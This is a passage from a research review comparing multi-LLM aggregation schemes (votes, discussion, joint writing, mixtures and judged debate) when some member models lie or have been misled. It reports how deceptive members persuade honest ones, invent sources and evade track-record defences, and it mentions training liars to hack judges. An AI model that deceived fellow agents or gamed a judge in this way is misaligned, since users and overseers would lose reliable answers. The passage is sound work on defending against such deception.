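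The weighted vote benefited from having liars in the group. It learned each member's pattern of errors from about 25 questions with known answers. If a member is wrong more often than chance, its choice of an answer counts as evidence against that answer, so a consistent liar is informative. Like any defence based on past records, the weighted vote fails if a member starts lying only after those questions.

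Stan and Napoletano also found that discussion helped the liars. In groups with two liars, the liars talked the honest member out of some right answers. A simpler version of the weighted vote was 93.3% accurate on the true-or-false claims in these groups when it used only opening answers, but 73.6% accurate when it used the whole discussion.

The other study, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), compared a vote among five models with two ways of combining their answers. In one, the models read each other's complete answers, revised their own and voted. In the other, they took turns adding short passages to a shared answer, produced five joint answers this way and voted on them. Between one and four of the models had a private hint that favoured a particular wrong answer. The experiment covered five model families and six sets of reasoning problems.

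| Average accuracy compared with a vote | One or two misled members | Three or four misled members |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discussion, then a vote | −5.2 points | +4.0 points |
| Joint writing, then a vote | +0.1 points | +25.1 points |

A vote almost always fails when most members are misled. *The Consensus Trap* proves that a rule cannot be reliable against both a lying minority and a slight lying majority if it counts only final answers and treats all members and answers alike. If three members say tuberculosis and two say sarcoidosis, the count is the same whether the two or the three are lying. Joint writing can do better because an honest member can correct a step before the others build on it. With three misled members, Llama 3.3 70B scored 11.1% with the vote and 68.5% with joint writing on one set of algebra problems.

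This is the strongest evidence for merging answers under attack, but the attack was fairly mild. The misled members had a hint rather than a goal of their own, and they often continued sound reasoning once someone else had started it. A determined liar might keep undoing the corrections. The problems also had steps that another model could check, and medical advice may not.

Neither study includes a judge who hears a debate and picks a side. No published experiment seems to have tested that design and a merging model against the same deceiver. Other work uses selection as a safeguard. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, separate evaluators score the members' answers and adopt the best one, but the paper doesn't compare the two designs either.

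### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Mixtral's score of 44.3% in a mixture with one liar is not directly comparable to the 76% that AI judges scored in the debates run by Khan and colleagues. Both experiments used stories from QuALITY that the final model could not read, but the debate judge chose between two answers and the aggregator chose among four, so guessing would have scored 50% in the debates and 25% in the mixture. The two protocols also differ in other ways.

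Five of the mixture's six contributors were honest, compared with one of the two debaters, so the mixture should have been the easier case. A fair test would use the same contributors in both designs and give the liar the same share of the text. Stan and Napoletano show that an unequal attack can be misleading. One method they tested ignored the council and merged six answers from a single model. It seemed immune to liars in the council, but it collapsed when the researchers corrupted that model.

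For a fair comparison, the judges and the aggregator also need the same access to evidence. Khan's judges had verified quotations, but the aggregator did not, so the liar could invent passages. Giving the aggregator verified quotations might protect it even if nothing else about the mixture changed.

Systems also differ in whether other members can respond to a liar. In the mixture's worst case, the liar wrote just before the aggregator, so no honest member could respond. Second-layer members could read lies from the first layer, but their task was to write a better answer, not to attack a false one. A mixture without rebuttals therefore differs from debate in whether members can answer each other, as well as in how it produces the final answer. Systems that pick a winner can lack rebuttals too. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a judge chooses between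 a true and a false answer, and neither side may respond to the other. Cooperative systems can also include rebuttals. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports that letting members challenge each other's work and adding a member to inspect messages together recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty members had introduced.

The same model should do the picking and the merging, because comparing a strong aggregator with a weak judge would measure differences between the models rather than the protocols. A vote cannot replace the judge, because it ignores arguments. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), selection rules that used a judge's rankings beat majority voting by about 7 points on the same eight candidates, mostly by choosing correct answers that were in the minority. When correct answers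 were in the majority, judging lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

Finally, the comparison needs a run without liars, because one design may be better from the start. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared the two endings with honest models on 42 tasks. Answers picked by a judge had a win rate of 81.0% against a single model, while merged answers had 17.9%. The win rates shrank by 53% to 67% when fully independent judges did the scoring, although selection stayed ahead. If such a gap remained after someone added a liar, it would say nothing about resistance to deception. What matters is how much each design loses:

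loss to deception = accuracy without the liar − accuracy with the liar.

On Stan and Napoletano's medical questions, one liar cost the vote 17.7 points and synthesis 22.7.

A direct test could start with an honest and a lying contributor and use four conditions. The same model would either pick one answer or merge the two, and the contributors either could or could not reply to each other first. This would separate the effect of picking or merging from the effect of the replies. The lying contributor should also be trained against the final model, since this could lead to judge hacking. In *The Consensus Trap* and the studies by Wolf and colleagues and by Stan and Napoletano, the liars only followed instructions.

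The test should also track the liar's individual claims, because a merged text can give the right answer and still repeat a falsehood. In another of Wolf and colleagues' examples, the question was how many of 12 eggs remain after someone drops two and eats five. The aggregator correctly answered five and rejected the liar's argument for a higher number. But it still told the user about the liar's made-up study of dropped eggs.
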